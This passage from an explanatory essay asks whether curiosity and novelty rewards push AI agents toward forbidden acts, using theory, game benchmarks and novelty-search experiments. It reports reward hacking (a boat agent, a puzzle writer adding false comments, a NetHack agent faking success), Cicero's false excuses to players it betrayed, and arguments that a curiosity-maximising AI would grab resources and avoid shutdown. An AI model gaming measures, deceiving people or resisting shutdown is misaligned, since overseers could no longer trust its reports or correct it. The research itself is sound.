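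Absolute prohibitions, though, allow no violations. One killing breaks a rule against killing, no matter how many lives the agent saves. A low rate is therefore not enough for a designer who needs a violation never to happen, and the theorem shows that an agent can't meet that requirement and also be asymptotically optimal while the violation stays accessible.

### Which agents the theorem covers

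An agent must try everything if it is guaranteed to succeed eventually in every computable world, but not merely because it can't rule any of those worlds out. AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward over every computable world-model, rules none of them out, yet it isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues discuss AIXI themselves, so their claim that their results apply to any agent that picks actions, observes the payoff and can't exclude any computable environment in advance is too broad by their own account.

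A simplified example shows why an agent may stop exploring. The agent has two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until an unknown date and 1 from then on, and the agent initially assigns a 50% probability to the date never coming. Each step counts for 90% as much as the one before. Trying the second action at the very start, and returning to the first if it fails, has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent instead tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward is about 99%. Another attempt then has an expected value of at most about 0.455, so the agent does better to choose the first action.

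An exploration bonus can reverse that choice. The agent loses half a point with each further attempt, so a constant bonus of more than 0.5 would keep it trying forever. The count-based bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ falls to 0.5 on the fourth visit and is smaller than the loss after that. If the second action were a forbidden act with no payoff, only the agent with the constant bonus would keep committing it.

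Most practical exploration methods lack the guarantee. In a common one, the agent takes a random action with a small probability that declines over time. Cohen and colleagues point out that this can miss features of an environment that appear only at ever longer intervals, and that simple methods of this kind are asymptotically optimal only in much narrower sets of environments. We therefore can't use the theorem to predict how often a particular game-playing program will do something forbidden.

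### Worlds with and without a way back

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes an ergodic environment, in which a suitable policy can get from any state to any other with probability 1. The agent can then, in principle, recover from any mistake. A video game that restarts after each death is close to ergodic. An agent in such an environment may still have to try everything, but it loses only time by trying the worst option.

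In the real world, some mistakes can't be undone. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. They consider exploration safe if it has no negative or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh its long-term value. Cohen and colleagues argue that theorists who assumed ergodicity may have prepared badly for dangerous environments, because the assumption rules out catastrophic failure. They propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor.

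Recoverability affects both how many violations an agent commits and how much harm they do, and it can raise one while lowering the other. If an agent's owners switch it off for good after its first theft, it steals once, whereas an agent whose world resets after every theft can steal again. An agent may therefore commit more violations per million steps in a simulator that makes them harmless than it would in the real world.

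Whether an action counts as reversible also depends on whose state the model tracks. A shop robot that insults a customer can return to the same spot with the same battery level, so a model that tracks only the robot will class the insult as reversible. The insult is no longer reversible if the model includes the customer's memory. A designer who assumes ergodicity has in effect decided to leave things like that memory out of the model.

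### Maximising curiosity itself

So far curiosity has been a means of earning some other reward. A designer could also make it the only goal, and people have long disagreed about what a very capable agent would then do.

The best-developed proposal comes from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention*, presented it as an account of how intelligent agents do or should work. The agent stores what it observes, looks for shorter descriptions of it, and seeks out experiences that are unpredictable at first but that it can quickly learn to compress. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, define compression progress as the reduction in the total length of two things: the description of the model, and the description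 of the data given the model. For data $D$, an old model $M$ and a new model $M'$, it is

$$\big[L(M)+L(D \mid M)\big]-\big[L(M')+L(D \mid M')\big]$$

where $L$ is length in bits. Suppose a table of planetary positions takes 100,000 bits to write out. If a law of motion takes 2,000 bits to state and leaves 30,000 bits of corrections, discovering the law earns 68,000 bits of progress. As with learning progress, static earns nothing, and neither does a law the agent already knows.

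According to *Unforeseen maximum*, an article on Arbital, a site that explained AI alignment, Schmidhuber proposed in a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit that gains in compression were the best and most moral goal for an AI. He expected this goal to lead to science and art. The article is written from the critics' side. The talk's title, as given in an attendee's report in Discover, refers to the principle behind curiosity, creativity, art, science, music and humour but doesn't mention morality, so the moral claim may have been less central to the talk than to the later dispute.

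Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objected from the audience. In a later lecture, transcribed in MIRI's *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky recalls replying that a device that encrypts streams of ones and zeros and then reveals the key would maximise this goal. Suppose the device encrypts a million ones with a 256-bit key. Until the key appears, the agent can't find any pattern and has to store about a million bits. Afterwards it needs only the key, a description of the cipher and the instruction "a million ones", so it has gained nearly a million bits. The device then picks a new key and starts again, which gains the agent many times more bits than discovering the law of planetary motion would.

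Arbital states the general problem like this. A designer compares the options that come to mind under a goal $U$ and finds that the best one, $\pi_1$ (doing art and science), is also good by the designer's own values $W$. The AI searches a larger set of options and finds $\pi_0$ (building the device), with

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_0] > \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_1] \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}[W \mid \pi_0] \ll \mathbb{E}[W \mid \pi_1]$$

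Yudkowsky made the wider case in a 2011 paper. Its short version, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), concludes that simple designs won't suffice and that a wise strategy would have an AI learn human values in detail.

The agent would not get bored with its device, because each new key yields as much reward as the last. In a LessWrong discussion of the longer version, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, one commenter argued that efficient optimisers do show boredom when they explore mostly unexplored territory. But this boredom is a means to an end, and the agent drops an activity only when it stops yielding reward.

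The objection is weaker against other measures of curiosity. A reasoner with unlimited computing power that knew how the device worked would be uncertain only about the key, and could learn at most 256 bits from the whole stream. The million-bit gain exists only because a real compressor can't search $2^{256}$ keys. A designer could therefore block this trick by measuring what the agent learns about the world instead of how much its files shrink. However, Arbital warns that a maximiser with one option blocked will often find a similar one.

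The device by itself is pointless but breaks no norm. The harm comes later, because an agent that maximises puzzles has a reason to take other people's computers and electricity and to avoid being switched off. MIRI's transcript makes the same point about agents that maximise paperclips or diamonds. If that is right, the danger comes from pursuing almost any simple goal with great power, and a curiosity-driven agent is no more dangerous than an equally powerful agent with another simple goal.

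Herrmann and Schmidhuber have since shifted the emphasis from past progress to expected future progress, because a system has to decide what to study before studying it. They model learning as a search for ever shorter programs that produce a given string of data, and prove that the chance of a further breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one. Experiments on three simple kinds of universal computer agreed with the theory. If the result carries over from single strings to sources of data, Yudkowsky's problem remains, because a device that has just produced a breakthrough would look like a promising source. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also hold that a truly open-ended system can't depend on people to filter what it generates, which would rule out one obvious way to enforce norms.

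### Would a curious AI keep people around?

Elon Musk drew a hopeful conclusion from the same idea when he presented xAI in July 2023. He argued that a maximally curious AI would be "pro-humanity", because to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity", and all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system together are probably less interesting (Fortune, 2023). He also preferred this plan to programming morality directly, which would require deciding whose morality to use.

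The fullest reply is Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), published on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Alexander points out that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies usually harms the flies. A curious AI might find suffering as interesting as flourishing, or let half of humanity flourish and use the other half as a control group. It might lose interest in people once it had learned enough about them, or decide that simulated people would take fewer resources to study. And if it measured interest by formal complexity, random noise might score higher than people.

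Alexander also doubts that anyone could build such an AI. Developers can reward behaviour that looks curious, but many different goals produce the same behaviour in training. An AI that wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system would explore jungles and icy moons just as a curious one would. Once powerful enough, it might prefer an empty solar system, where it could be certain of everything. *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful*, another critique, argues that maximal curiosity is about as hard to instil as human values and wouldn't protect people even if it worked.

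Some of these scenarios are deliberately extravagant, and Alexander calls the discussion "a bit overdramatic". The random-noise example doesn't apply to an agent rewarded for compression progress, because noise earns it no reward. Musk's argument also has some merit. People keep producing new languages, inventions and disputes, so a patient, curious agent would have a reason to preserve them as an irreplaceable source of things to learn. But it could do that by keeping people as a zoo keeps animals, and the argument gives it no reason to care whether they are free or happy. The argument also assumes that an AI would find the same things interesting as people do, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that what helps a human learn doesn't necessarily help a machine with a different architecture and different knowledge.

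The argument in the control-group example, unlike the one about resources, is specific to curiosity. People learn what causes what by intervening, and norms forbid many informative interventions, such as withholding treatment from sick people. Because people mostly obey those norms, there is little data on the results, so a learner trained on human records may expect to learn more from a forbidden experiment than from one that scientists have already run many times. That would be a reason to expect enrichment. A great deal of what people have left unexplored is merely tedious, like counting the pebbles on a particular beach, and the size of the enrichment depends on how much of the rest is forbidden.

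## Experiments with curiosity-driven agents

Only experiments can measure how often an exploration bonus used in practice leads to forbidden acts. The closest experiments so far used video games and simulated robots. Most recorded scores, deaths and falls, which are at best stand-ins for norm violations. A few benchmarks label the actions themselves as right or wrong.

### How random network distillation works

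The agent that jumped over skulls in Montezuma's Revenge used random network distillation, a method from 2018. It has four steps:

1. Before training, the designers create two neural networks that each turn a game screen into a list of numbers. They freeze the first network, the target, at its random initial settings.
2. For each new screen $x$, the program compares the target's output $f(x)$ with the output $\hat f(x)$ of the second network, the predictor. The bonus is the squared error $\|\hat f(x)-f(x)\|^2$.
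3. The program trains the predictor on the screens the agent has seen. The error falls for those screens and for similar ones, but stays high for screens unlike any of them.
4. A learning algorithm changes the agent's behaviour so that it collects more of the bonus and the game score combined.

Burda and colleagues used images of handwritten digits to check that the error is larger for less familiar inputs. They trained predictors on mixtures of zeros and a second digit in varying proportions. The more examples of the second digit the training data contained, the smaller the predictor's error on new images of that digit. A predictor could in principle learn to copy the target perfectly, which would eliminate the bonus for every screen, but this did not happen with ordinary training.

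The same rule sets the bonus for a new screen whether it shows something good, such as a treasure room, or something bad, such as a way to die.

Burda and colleagues also let the bonus total run on into the next game after a game over. In most reinforcement learning on games, the agent's expected reward stops when the game ends, so an agent that dies loses everything it could have collected afterwards. They kept this rule for the game score, because otherwise an agent could pick up an early reward, die and repeat. To explain why the bonus should carry over, they give the example of a player who tries a tricky manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room. If it fails, the player loses only the time it takes to replay the familiar part of the game. Agents trained on the bonus alone found more rooms when the bonus carried over between games, and one run reached 21 of the 24 rooms on the first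 level.

### Jumping over skulls

Once the agents had run out of reliable points, they got on and off disappearing bridges as well as returning to skulls and laser gates. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in another game, Pitfall!. They tentatively suggest that dangerous states stay rare in the agent's experience. This fits the way the bonus works, because the predictor still gets rare screens wrong. For example, an agent can stand between two laser gates only if it has survived the first, which an unskilled agent rarely does.

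This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The bonus should shrink as an agent spends hours jumping over a skull, because the experience becomes common. It may shrink slowly because the positions of the skull and the agent combine into many slightly different screens. The game score may also matter, because once the agent can't reach any more points, losing a life doesn't lower its final score, and even a small bonus is worth the risk.

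The evidence is also limited. Burda and colleagues noticed the behaviour while watching their agents, and did not count how often agents with and without the bonus approached dangerous objects. They labelled the peaks in the bonus during one successful game. Eight peaks coincided with a narrow escape from an enemy, four with losing a life, three with passing a difficult obstacle and two with picking up an object. But Montezuma's Revenge is full of deadly things, so most peaks would coincide with danger under any measure of novelty.

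### Curious agents that stayed alive

In the same year, Burda and colleagues published a large-scale study in which agents trained on curiosity alone mostly avoided dying. The study covered 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a robot ant and two mazes. The agents' only reward was their prediction error, and they received no score and no signal when a game ended.

In Breakout, where a player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated as the game goes on. Losing the last life restores the full wall, which the agent has seen many times and can predict well. An agent rewarded for prediction errors therefore earns more reward by continuing to play. Burda and colleagues found that this incentive kept agents alive in other games too. When curious agents controlled both sides in Pong, their rallies grew so long that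 they broke the game's emulator.

The agents also scored surprisingly well. The study compared several ways of reducing a screen to a few features before predicting it. Curious agents beat randomly acting ones in 75% of the Atari games when the features were learned by working out which action led from one screen to the next, and in 70% when the features came from a fixed random network. A curious agent did worse than a random one in a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey.

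Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity and score go together because game designers set up "curriculums" that guide players. If the interesting things lie along the intended path, an agent that looks for novelty will follow it. This limits what we can infer from the result about other environments, such as hospitals and power stations, which nobody arranged so that the most novel action is also the right one.

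The same rule explains both 2018 papers' findings about danger, even though they seem to conflict. The agent earns a bonus for situations that are rare in its experience, such as standing next to a skull, while dying sends it back to an opening screen it has seen thousands of times. Curiosity discourages this restart rather than the moment of death, which can itself be novel, as the four peaks at lost lives suggest.

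If this carries over to norm violations, what happens after a violation matters as much as the violation itself. An agent that is switched off or reset after each theft has less to gain from stealing than one whose thefts lead to a chase it has never seen before.

### When falling is the novel option

Death can also lead to something unfamiliar. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) tested curious agents in environments where surprising things happen whatever the agent does. In Tetris, agents using random network distillation or an older prediction-error bonus built increasingly varied piles of blocks instead of clearing rows, and their scores got worse during training. In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, the agents took more damage from fireballs as training went on. Simulated humanoids with these bonuses jumped off a cliff and a pedestal, which maximised both the variety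 and the number of their falls.

Berseth and colleagues tested the opposite reward, which is higher for states that resemble those already seen in the current episode. Agents trained on it played Tetris almost perfectly, dodged fireballs and braced themselves at the edge of the cliff. The researchers also added novelty bonuses to the ordinary task reward in Tetris and one of the Doom scenarios, which generally made performance significantly worse. A test of drift would need a similar comparison, but would have to count norm violations instead of lost games and damage.

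The researchers chose these environments because they suit an agent that avoids surprise, unlike most Atari games. A later method switches between seeking and avoiding surprise, and *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that its agent ended up seeking surprise in a maze and avoiding it in Tetris. Neither objective is safe in every environment. For example, seeking surprise discourages losing in Breakout, because every restart looks the same, but it can reward a humanoid for falling off a cliff, because there are many different ways to fall.

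### Drift toward noise

An agent can also maximise surprise without doing anything dangerous or useful. The standard example is a television in a maze. In the large-scale study by Burda and colleagues, agents learned to reach the goal far more slowly when the television was present, although some got there after enough training.

This noisy-TV problem also appeared in Montezuma's Revenge. Burda and colleagues replaced their bonus with one that rewarded errors in predicting the next screen, and changed nothing else in the method. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so an agent at the edge of a room couldn't predict whether its next step would take it into the next room. The agent kept moving back and forth between two rooms. The original bonus, which didn't have this flaw, had led the agent to jump over skulls in the same game.

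The problem remains unsolved. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) compared seven bonuses in a simple driving task with an extra action that replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many each agent visited. The table shows results for three of the bonuses.

| Bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
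|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on features the agent can control | 91% | 13% |
| Random network distillation | 46% | 28% |
| Learning progress | 77% | 67% |

The learning-progress bonus is Hou and colleagues' own method. It trains an extra network to estimate how large the prediction error was before the last update, and rewards the agent for the difference between that estimate and the current error.

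Some of the failure comes from the objectives themselves and would remain even with perfect learning. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe a machine with an alarm that will either ring once after an unknown delay or never ring. At the start, the agent can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves a display switched off, or play with the display, which shows random digits and colours and reveals nothing about the alarm. Viteri and colleagues prove that every policy that maximises surprisal skips the inspection. So does every policy that maximises a count-based bonus, if the agent adds up its reward over 64 steps or more.

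An agent that watches random colours on a television breaks no norm, unless it is neglecting a task such as checking an alarm. Noise may even reduce the number of violations, because an agent that keeps watching it has less opportunity to commit them. Methods that ignore noise would remove this accidental protection, much as a coherence filter can raise the enrichment ratio by discarding harmless nonsense. Any test of drift is therefore worth repeating with these newer bonuses, since a reassuring result for an agent that spent its time watching noise would not apply to them.

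### Fatal danger in a grid world

In *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025), Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu compared several motivations for an agent moving on a small grid with walls, ice and lava. Ice makes the agent slide unpredictably, and stepping into lava kills it and ends the episode. The agent starts in a corner, behind a narrow gap between walls and lava. It can reach a larger area beyond by an icy shortcut or by a longer but more reliable route.

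The researchers gave agents one of three rewards or a combination:

- Novelty is the surprisal of a state, based on how often the agent has visited it.
- Information gain is how much the agent expects an observation to change its model of the world.
- Empowerment is how much control the agent has over what happens next. It is high where different actions have different, predictable results, and low on ice.

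The first set of agents knew their exact position and direction, and learned by counting what followed each action. Over 10,000 steps, the agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most states, but it often slipped into lava while learning to predict the ice. The agent rewarded for empowerment never died, because it never left its starting area. An agent given the sum of the two rewards explored most of the grid and discovered more states per death. Combining the rewards helped less in a second set of agents, which had to learn from images.

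Mantiuk and colleagues plot deaths as curves without giving death rates as numbers, so the ranking is more informative than the size of the differences. The cause of the deaths is clearer. The reward came from the ice, which stayed unpredictable, and not from the lava next to it, so the agent kept returning to the ice. If the designers had put the ice away from the lava, the same agent would probably have died less often. The explanation proposed for the skulls was instead that the dangerous state itself was rare.

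A further experiment separated danger from unpredictability by training agents in four kinds of grid, which were either harmful or harmless and had either fixed or random features. The researchers then measured how well the agents collected ordinary rewards in new grids. Novelty and information gain helped most in the predictable grids, and empowerment in the unpredictable ones. Because the researchers did not measure how often the agents ran into harm, the experiment does not show whether danger attracts curious agents when nothing about it is random.

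### Games with moral labels

Text adventure games are closer to a suitable test of the thesis than tasks where a robot can harm only itself, such as by falling into lava. Players can steal, lie and kill, and annotators can label each act. For *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) had annotators label 25 games this way, which took six months and meant going through more than 400,000 lines of source code. Each immoral act has a degree from 1 to 3 (theft is 2 and murder is 3), and an episode's immorality score is the sum of these degrees for harm to others.

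| Agent | Immorality per episode | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among a language model's suggestions | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| NAIL, which explores by hand-written rules | 2.59 | 0.88% |
| CALM, which learns which suggestions earn points | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Walkthrough by a human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

NAIL is the only agent here designed around exploration, and it scored slightly lower than random choice. But it has no exploration bonus and differs from the other agents in many ways, so this is weak evidence against the thesis. The expert walkthroughs have by far the highest score because they cover whole games. Hendrycks and colleagues found that 17.2% of the rewarded actions in the walkthroughs were immoral.

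MACHIAVELLI, a later benchmark, consists of 134 text games with labels for acts such as deception, spying and killing. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues tested agents on ten of these games in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025). An agent trained only to earn points, with no reward for novelty, committed 62% more violations than a random player and collected about two and a half times as many points.

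Getting further in these games involves more stealing and killing, which would complicate a test of exploration bonuses. A bonus often helps an agent get further in a game, as it did in Montezuma's Revenge, so an agent with a bonus might commit more violations simply because it plays better. Researchers would have to compare agents that had made equal progress, or remove the points and compare a purely curious agent with a random one.

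No known experiment runs the same agent through morally labelled games with and without an exploration bonus. The benchmarks would allow this comparison. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, tracked immoral actions throughout training, which is the record needed to measure drift.

More recent benchmarks test agents under other pressures. *Survival Games* (2025) scores language-model agents on wrongdoing such as killing, stealing and deception when food is scarce. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) contains 98 small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, each with a ranked list of norms. In one of them, an agent can let a trolley kill five people, divert it so that it kills three, or push one person in front of it. The baseline agents use safe reinforcement learning, which limits how much harm an agent may do while it pursues its task.

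MoralityGym would be fairly easy to adapt, because it works with standard learning algorithms and records norm violations separately from the reward. But apart from walking around, almost the only things to try in these worlds are pulling levers and pushing people, so a curious agent would probably score badly simply because exploring means hurting someone. A fair test would need plenty of harmless things to discover as well.

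*ABHBench* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested 12 models on scenes from Detroit: Become Human, a video game about androids. The study adds no exploration bonus, but it samples each decision many times, which gives an estimate of each choice's probability. Researchers could use those estimates to calculate an enrichment ratio, which would show whether a model's rarest choices are more often harmful.

One of the paper's own dilemmas shows how much the result would depend on the model and the labels. An android can obtain information vital to human safety by killing another android. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, chose to kill in about 5% of trials, a surprisal of 4.3 bits. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini chose to kill every time, so its surprisal was zero. When a similar choice comes up in the game, Li and colleagues label shooting the android as preventing harm to humans and refusing as allowing it. By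 those labels, GPT-4.1's surprising choice would be the acceptable one.

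## Novelty search and open-ended systems: experiments and case reports

Exploration bonuses usually supplement another reward, such as a game score, but novelty search in its original form rewards only novelty. If rewarding the unexpected leads to unacceptable results, the effect should be easy to see in novelty search.

### How the search works

Suppose researchers want a robot that can find its way through a maze. They start with a population of random controllers, run each one in the maze, and reduce each run to a behaviour description, a short list of numbers. In the original maze experiments, this was the robot's final position. The novelty score is the average distance to the nearest neighbours, so a robot that stops 2, 3 and 4 metres from its three nearest neighbours scores 3. The program breeds from the high scorers, makes random changes to their offspring, and repeats the process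 with the offspring.

Novelty search compares each behaviour with an archive of past behaviours as well as with the current population. *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* (Kistemaker and Whiteson, 2011) describes a version in which a behaviour enters the archive if its novelty score exceeds a threshold. The program raises the threshold when too many behaviours get in and lowers it when too few do. The archive makes the loss of novelty permanent. Once enough robots have stopped in a corner, another one that stops there scores close to zero, even if the rest of the current population is somewhere else.

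The program can only change existing controllers at random and measure the results. It can't aim for an unexplored spot, so it depends on new behaviours leading to further new ones. Lehman and Stanley argue that this often works better than pursuing a goal directly, because progress toward a goal can be misleading. Their example is a Chinese finger trap, which a person can only escape by first pushing their fingers further in. In their maze experiments, novelty search needed significantly fewer evaluations to find a successful robot than a search that rewarded progress toward the goal.

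Lehman and Stanley also expect novelty search to produce increasingly complex behaviour, because there are only so many simple ways to behave. If they are right, whether an experiment detects drift could depend on how long it runs. Simple violations, such as driving into people, would appear early and soon stop being new, while elaborate ones, such as a fraud with many steps, would appear late if at all. A short run might show violations becoming rarer in a system that would produce more of them in a long run.

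### How the behaviour description decides what is new

When two controllers have the same description, the program treats them as the same behaviour. Kistemaker and Whiteson argue that this helps the search if the controllers' descendants are about equally likely to reach any given level of performance. If not, it can harm the search, because the program may overlook the more promising controller. The researchers' experiments in mazes and a simple artificial problem largely supported this.

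The description also determines whether the search tends to produce violations. If the description records only where a delivery robot stops, knocking over a pedestrian on the way does not affect the robot's chances of reproducing.

Adding the number of people hit to the description, even just to keep track of it, would make things much worse. A robot that hits one person would count as new, as would one that hits five or twenty, and the program would breed from each of them. Novelty search rewards variation in every number in the description, so a measure of harm has to be used in some other way, such as a test that a candidate must pass before its novelty counts.

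*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a real but harmless example from Batra and colleagues, who searched for different ways a simulated humanoid could walk. They described each gait by the proportion of time each foot touched the ground, and looked for gaits with every possible value. The simulator normally stops a run when the robot's torso drops too low. When the researchers removed this rule to see what would happen, the humanoid immediately fell over and pushed itself along with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air. Each foot touched the ground almost 0% of the time, which the researchers had assumed was impossible. If they had described gaits by something else, such as the robot's speed at each moment, sliding on the hips might not have counted as new.

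### Mazes without an outer wall

Novelty search becomes much less reliable when there is no limit to the possible behaviours. If a maze has no outer wall, for example, a robot can leave it and keep stopping in new places in the empty space outside, each of which earns a high novelty score.

In *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (2010), Lehman and Stanley proposed giving a novelty score of zero to any candidate that fails a minimal criterion. They took the idea from nature, where every organism has to survive and reproduce but can do so in countless ways. In two maze experiments, novelty search with a minimal criterion found solutions more consistently than either plain novelty search or a search that rewarded progress. In *Constrained Novelty Search*, Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius attribute the minimal criterion's advantage over plain novelty search to the time the plain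 version spent exploring outside the maze.

The robots went outside because there was more room there for new final positions. A robot in an empty field breaks no norm, so this isn't evidence of drift toward violations, but the same mechanism could apply to them. Novelty search would spend much of its time on forbidden behaviour if the forbidden region contained many behaviours with different descriptions. If that region were small or monotonous, the search would soon exhaust it.

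### Valid and invalid game levels

Liapis and colleagues report how often unconstrained novelty search breaks a rule. They used it to design maps for strategy games, in which players gather resources and attack each other's bases. Each map is a grid of tiles that can be open ground, obstacles, bases or resources. A map is valid if every base has a path to every other base and every resource. The distance between two maps is the proportion of tiles that differ.

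The researchers compared plain novelty search, novelty search with a minimal criterion, and two methods of their own that keep valid and invalid maps in separate populations. Both of their methods select valid maps for novelty, measured only against other valid maps. One method favours invalid maps with fewer missing paths, to breed them toward validity, while the other selects invalid maps for novelty too. Offspring move to the other population if they gain or lose validity.

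The researchers ran each method 50 times, for 100 generations of 100 maps each. The table shows the average number of valid maps among the final 100 when the program created new maps mainly by combining two parents. The first row gives the rate of valid maps among a million random ones.

| Method | Small maps (64 tiles) | Medium maps (144 tiles) | Large maps (256 tiles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random generation | 3 | 0.085 | 0.001 |
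| Plain novelty search | 14.7 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Minimal criterion | 96.7 | 94.7 | 85.9 |
| Two populations, invalid maps bred toward validity | 51.6 | 50.1 | 48.9 |
| Two populations, both bred for novelty | 48.9 | 47.5 | 44.1 |

The minimal criterion's high figures on larger maps exclude the runs that failed. Only 7 of its 50 runs found a valid large map, because every map scores zero and the search is random until one turns up. Breeding the invalid maps toward validity succeeded in all 50 runs. The figures near 50 in the last two rows are partly due to a rule that let valid maps produce at least half of the offspring. Without that rule, the two methods ended with 23.4 and 1.2 valid large maps.

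Plain novelty search found a valid large map in 34 of 50 runs but rarely kept it. Often a single valid map appeared in one generation and was gone by the next, because validity had no effect on selection.

These results don't clearly support drift. Plain novelty search produced about 5 times as many valid small maps as random generation, and about 14 times as many valid medium ones. But random generation is a poor control, because a search that breeds from earlier maps can pass on open paths from parent to offspring whatever it selects for. There was also little room for the share of invalid maps to rise. If 97% of random small maps are invalid, the enrichment ratio can't exceed 1.03.

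The researchers also started some runs with only valid maps, so the invalid share had plenty of room to rise. When the program created new maps by mutation alone, plain novelty search ended with 11.5 valid maps out of 100 for small maps, 1.6 for medium and 1.3 for large. This loss may not be due entirely to selection for novelty, because mutation adds obstacles, which block paths, and would do so even if the program chose parents at random. Runs that started from random maps ended with almost the same numbers of valid small and medium maps (10.9 and 1.7), which suggests that the starting point hardly mattered. The experiment did not include runs with randomly chosen parents, which would show how much of the loss is due to selection for novelty.

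Even with that control, an invalid map would be only a proxy for a norm violation. An unreachable base spoils a game without wronging anyone, and a map whose obstacles spell out a slur could still be valid. *Enhancements to Constrained Novelty Search* (2013), the conference version of the work, tested only whether a map was playable and left out aims such as fairness, on the grounds that an unfair map makes a game less entertaining but still playable.

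Validity is also unusually easy to measure, because a program can check it exactly and count the missing paths. No such program exists for cruelty or deceit, and it isn't obvious how to measure how close an insult is to being acceptable. Almost all random maps are invalid, but a random string of words is usually gibberish and breaks no moral rule. The experiments do show that selecting for novelty does little to preserve a property that is easy to lose by accident.

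### Collections of surprising cases

People who worry about creative AI often cite anecdotes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collected stories from researchers in evolutionary algorithms and artificial life. Its successor, *AI Finds A Way*, covers machine learning more broadly, with 26 cases from the work of more than 100 researchers. What we can learn about novelty from each case depends on what the system was optimising. The table gives four examples, of which the falling creatures come from the earlier collection.

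| System | What the designers rewarded | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated creatures | Horizontal speed | Tall, rigid bodies evolved and gained speed by falling over |
| Agent in a boat-racing game | Game score | The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets whenever they reappeared |
| Agent in Pokémon Red | Unfamiliar screens | The agent stayed near animated flowers and water |
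| Language model that writes programming puzzles | An archive of puzzles covering many combinations of skills | The model added comments claiming skills that the code didn't use |

The creatures and the boat were rewarded for maximising a score, not for novelty. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, and still scored about 20% more than human players. This is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a measure without doing what its designers wanted. The behaviour surprised the researchers, but it was very repetitive, so a bonus for unfamiliar states would have shrunk with every lap and given the boat an incentive to leave the lagoon.

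In another, even more repetitive case from the collection, an OpenAI team over-optimised a language model for positive sentiment, and it steered every story toward a wedding party. Such cases are evidence that optimising a flawed measure is risky, but that risk is not specific to novelty objectives.

Some violations in the collection are also predictable. Cicero, Meta's program for the board game Diplomacy, sometimes stopped answering a player it was about to betray and later apologised for not seeing the player's message in time. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the project, presumes it gave this excuse because people in the training data often do so after a silence. If he is right, the false excuse had low surprisal.

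The other two systems in the table did receive a reward for novelty or variety. The Pokémon agent's flower-watching is another example of the noisy-TV problem and doesn't violate a norm. Peter Whidden, who designed the agent, fixed the problem by requiring a bigger difference between screens before the agent earned a reward.

The puzzle writer comes closer to a violation, because its comments were false. A second language model relied on those comments when it labelled the skills each puzzle required, so the archive appeared to fill with varied puzzles even though much of the code was simple and unrelated to its labels. This happened in a test that started with only three puzzles, and the researchers stopped it by hiding the comments from the labeller. The reward for variety did lead to false statements here, but the mechanism was the same as with the boat, since the model was exploiting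 a flawed measure, in this case a measure of variety.

A case from NetHack, a dungeon game, suggests how combining novelty with an ordinary score might produce false successes. Klissarov and colleagues rewarded an agent for finding a character called the Oracle, deep in the dungeon, and added a second reward based on a language model's judgement of what looks like progress. The agent was scored as successful in 40% of its attempts, but many of these successes were false. It had learned to make itself hallucinate by killing and eating a yellow mold on the first level, then wait until some other monster looked like the Oracle.

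Agents trained with earlier methods had not found this trick. The researchers speculate that the added reward made the agent explore more deeply and reach rarer parts of the game. The reward for finding the Oracle then reinforced the trick. Violations could become more common in the same way even if surprising outputs were no more likely than others to be violations. Exploration would only have to find a high-scoring violation once, and the ordinary score would then reinforce it. Researchers could test this explanation by training the same agent with and without the exploration reward and counting how often each version finds an exploit.

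The collections can't show how often such cases occur. Dharna and colleagues chose cases because they were surprising and instructive. Twelve of the 26 appear under reward hacking and eight under superhuman performance or science, but these proportions reflect the editors' choices. Researchers have little reason to submit a novelty search that produced only odd, harmless ways of walking. To calculate an enrichment ratio, they would need the violation rate among all outputs, including those too dull to report.

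Some of the surprises were also welcome. Libratus, a poker program, broke a descriptive norm of expert play by sometimes betting around $10,000 when there was only $100 or $200 in the pot. Top players had avoided such bets because they associated them with bad players, but they began making them after losing to Libratus.

### Systems that change their own code

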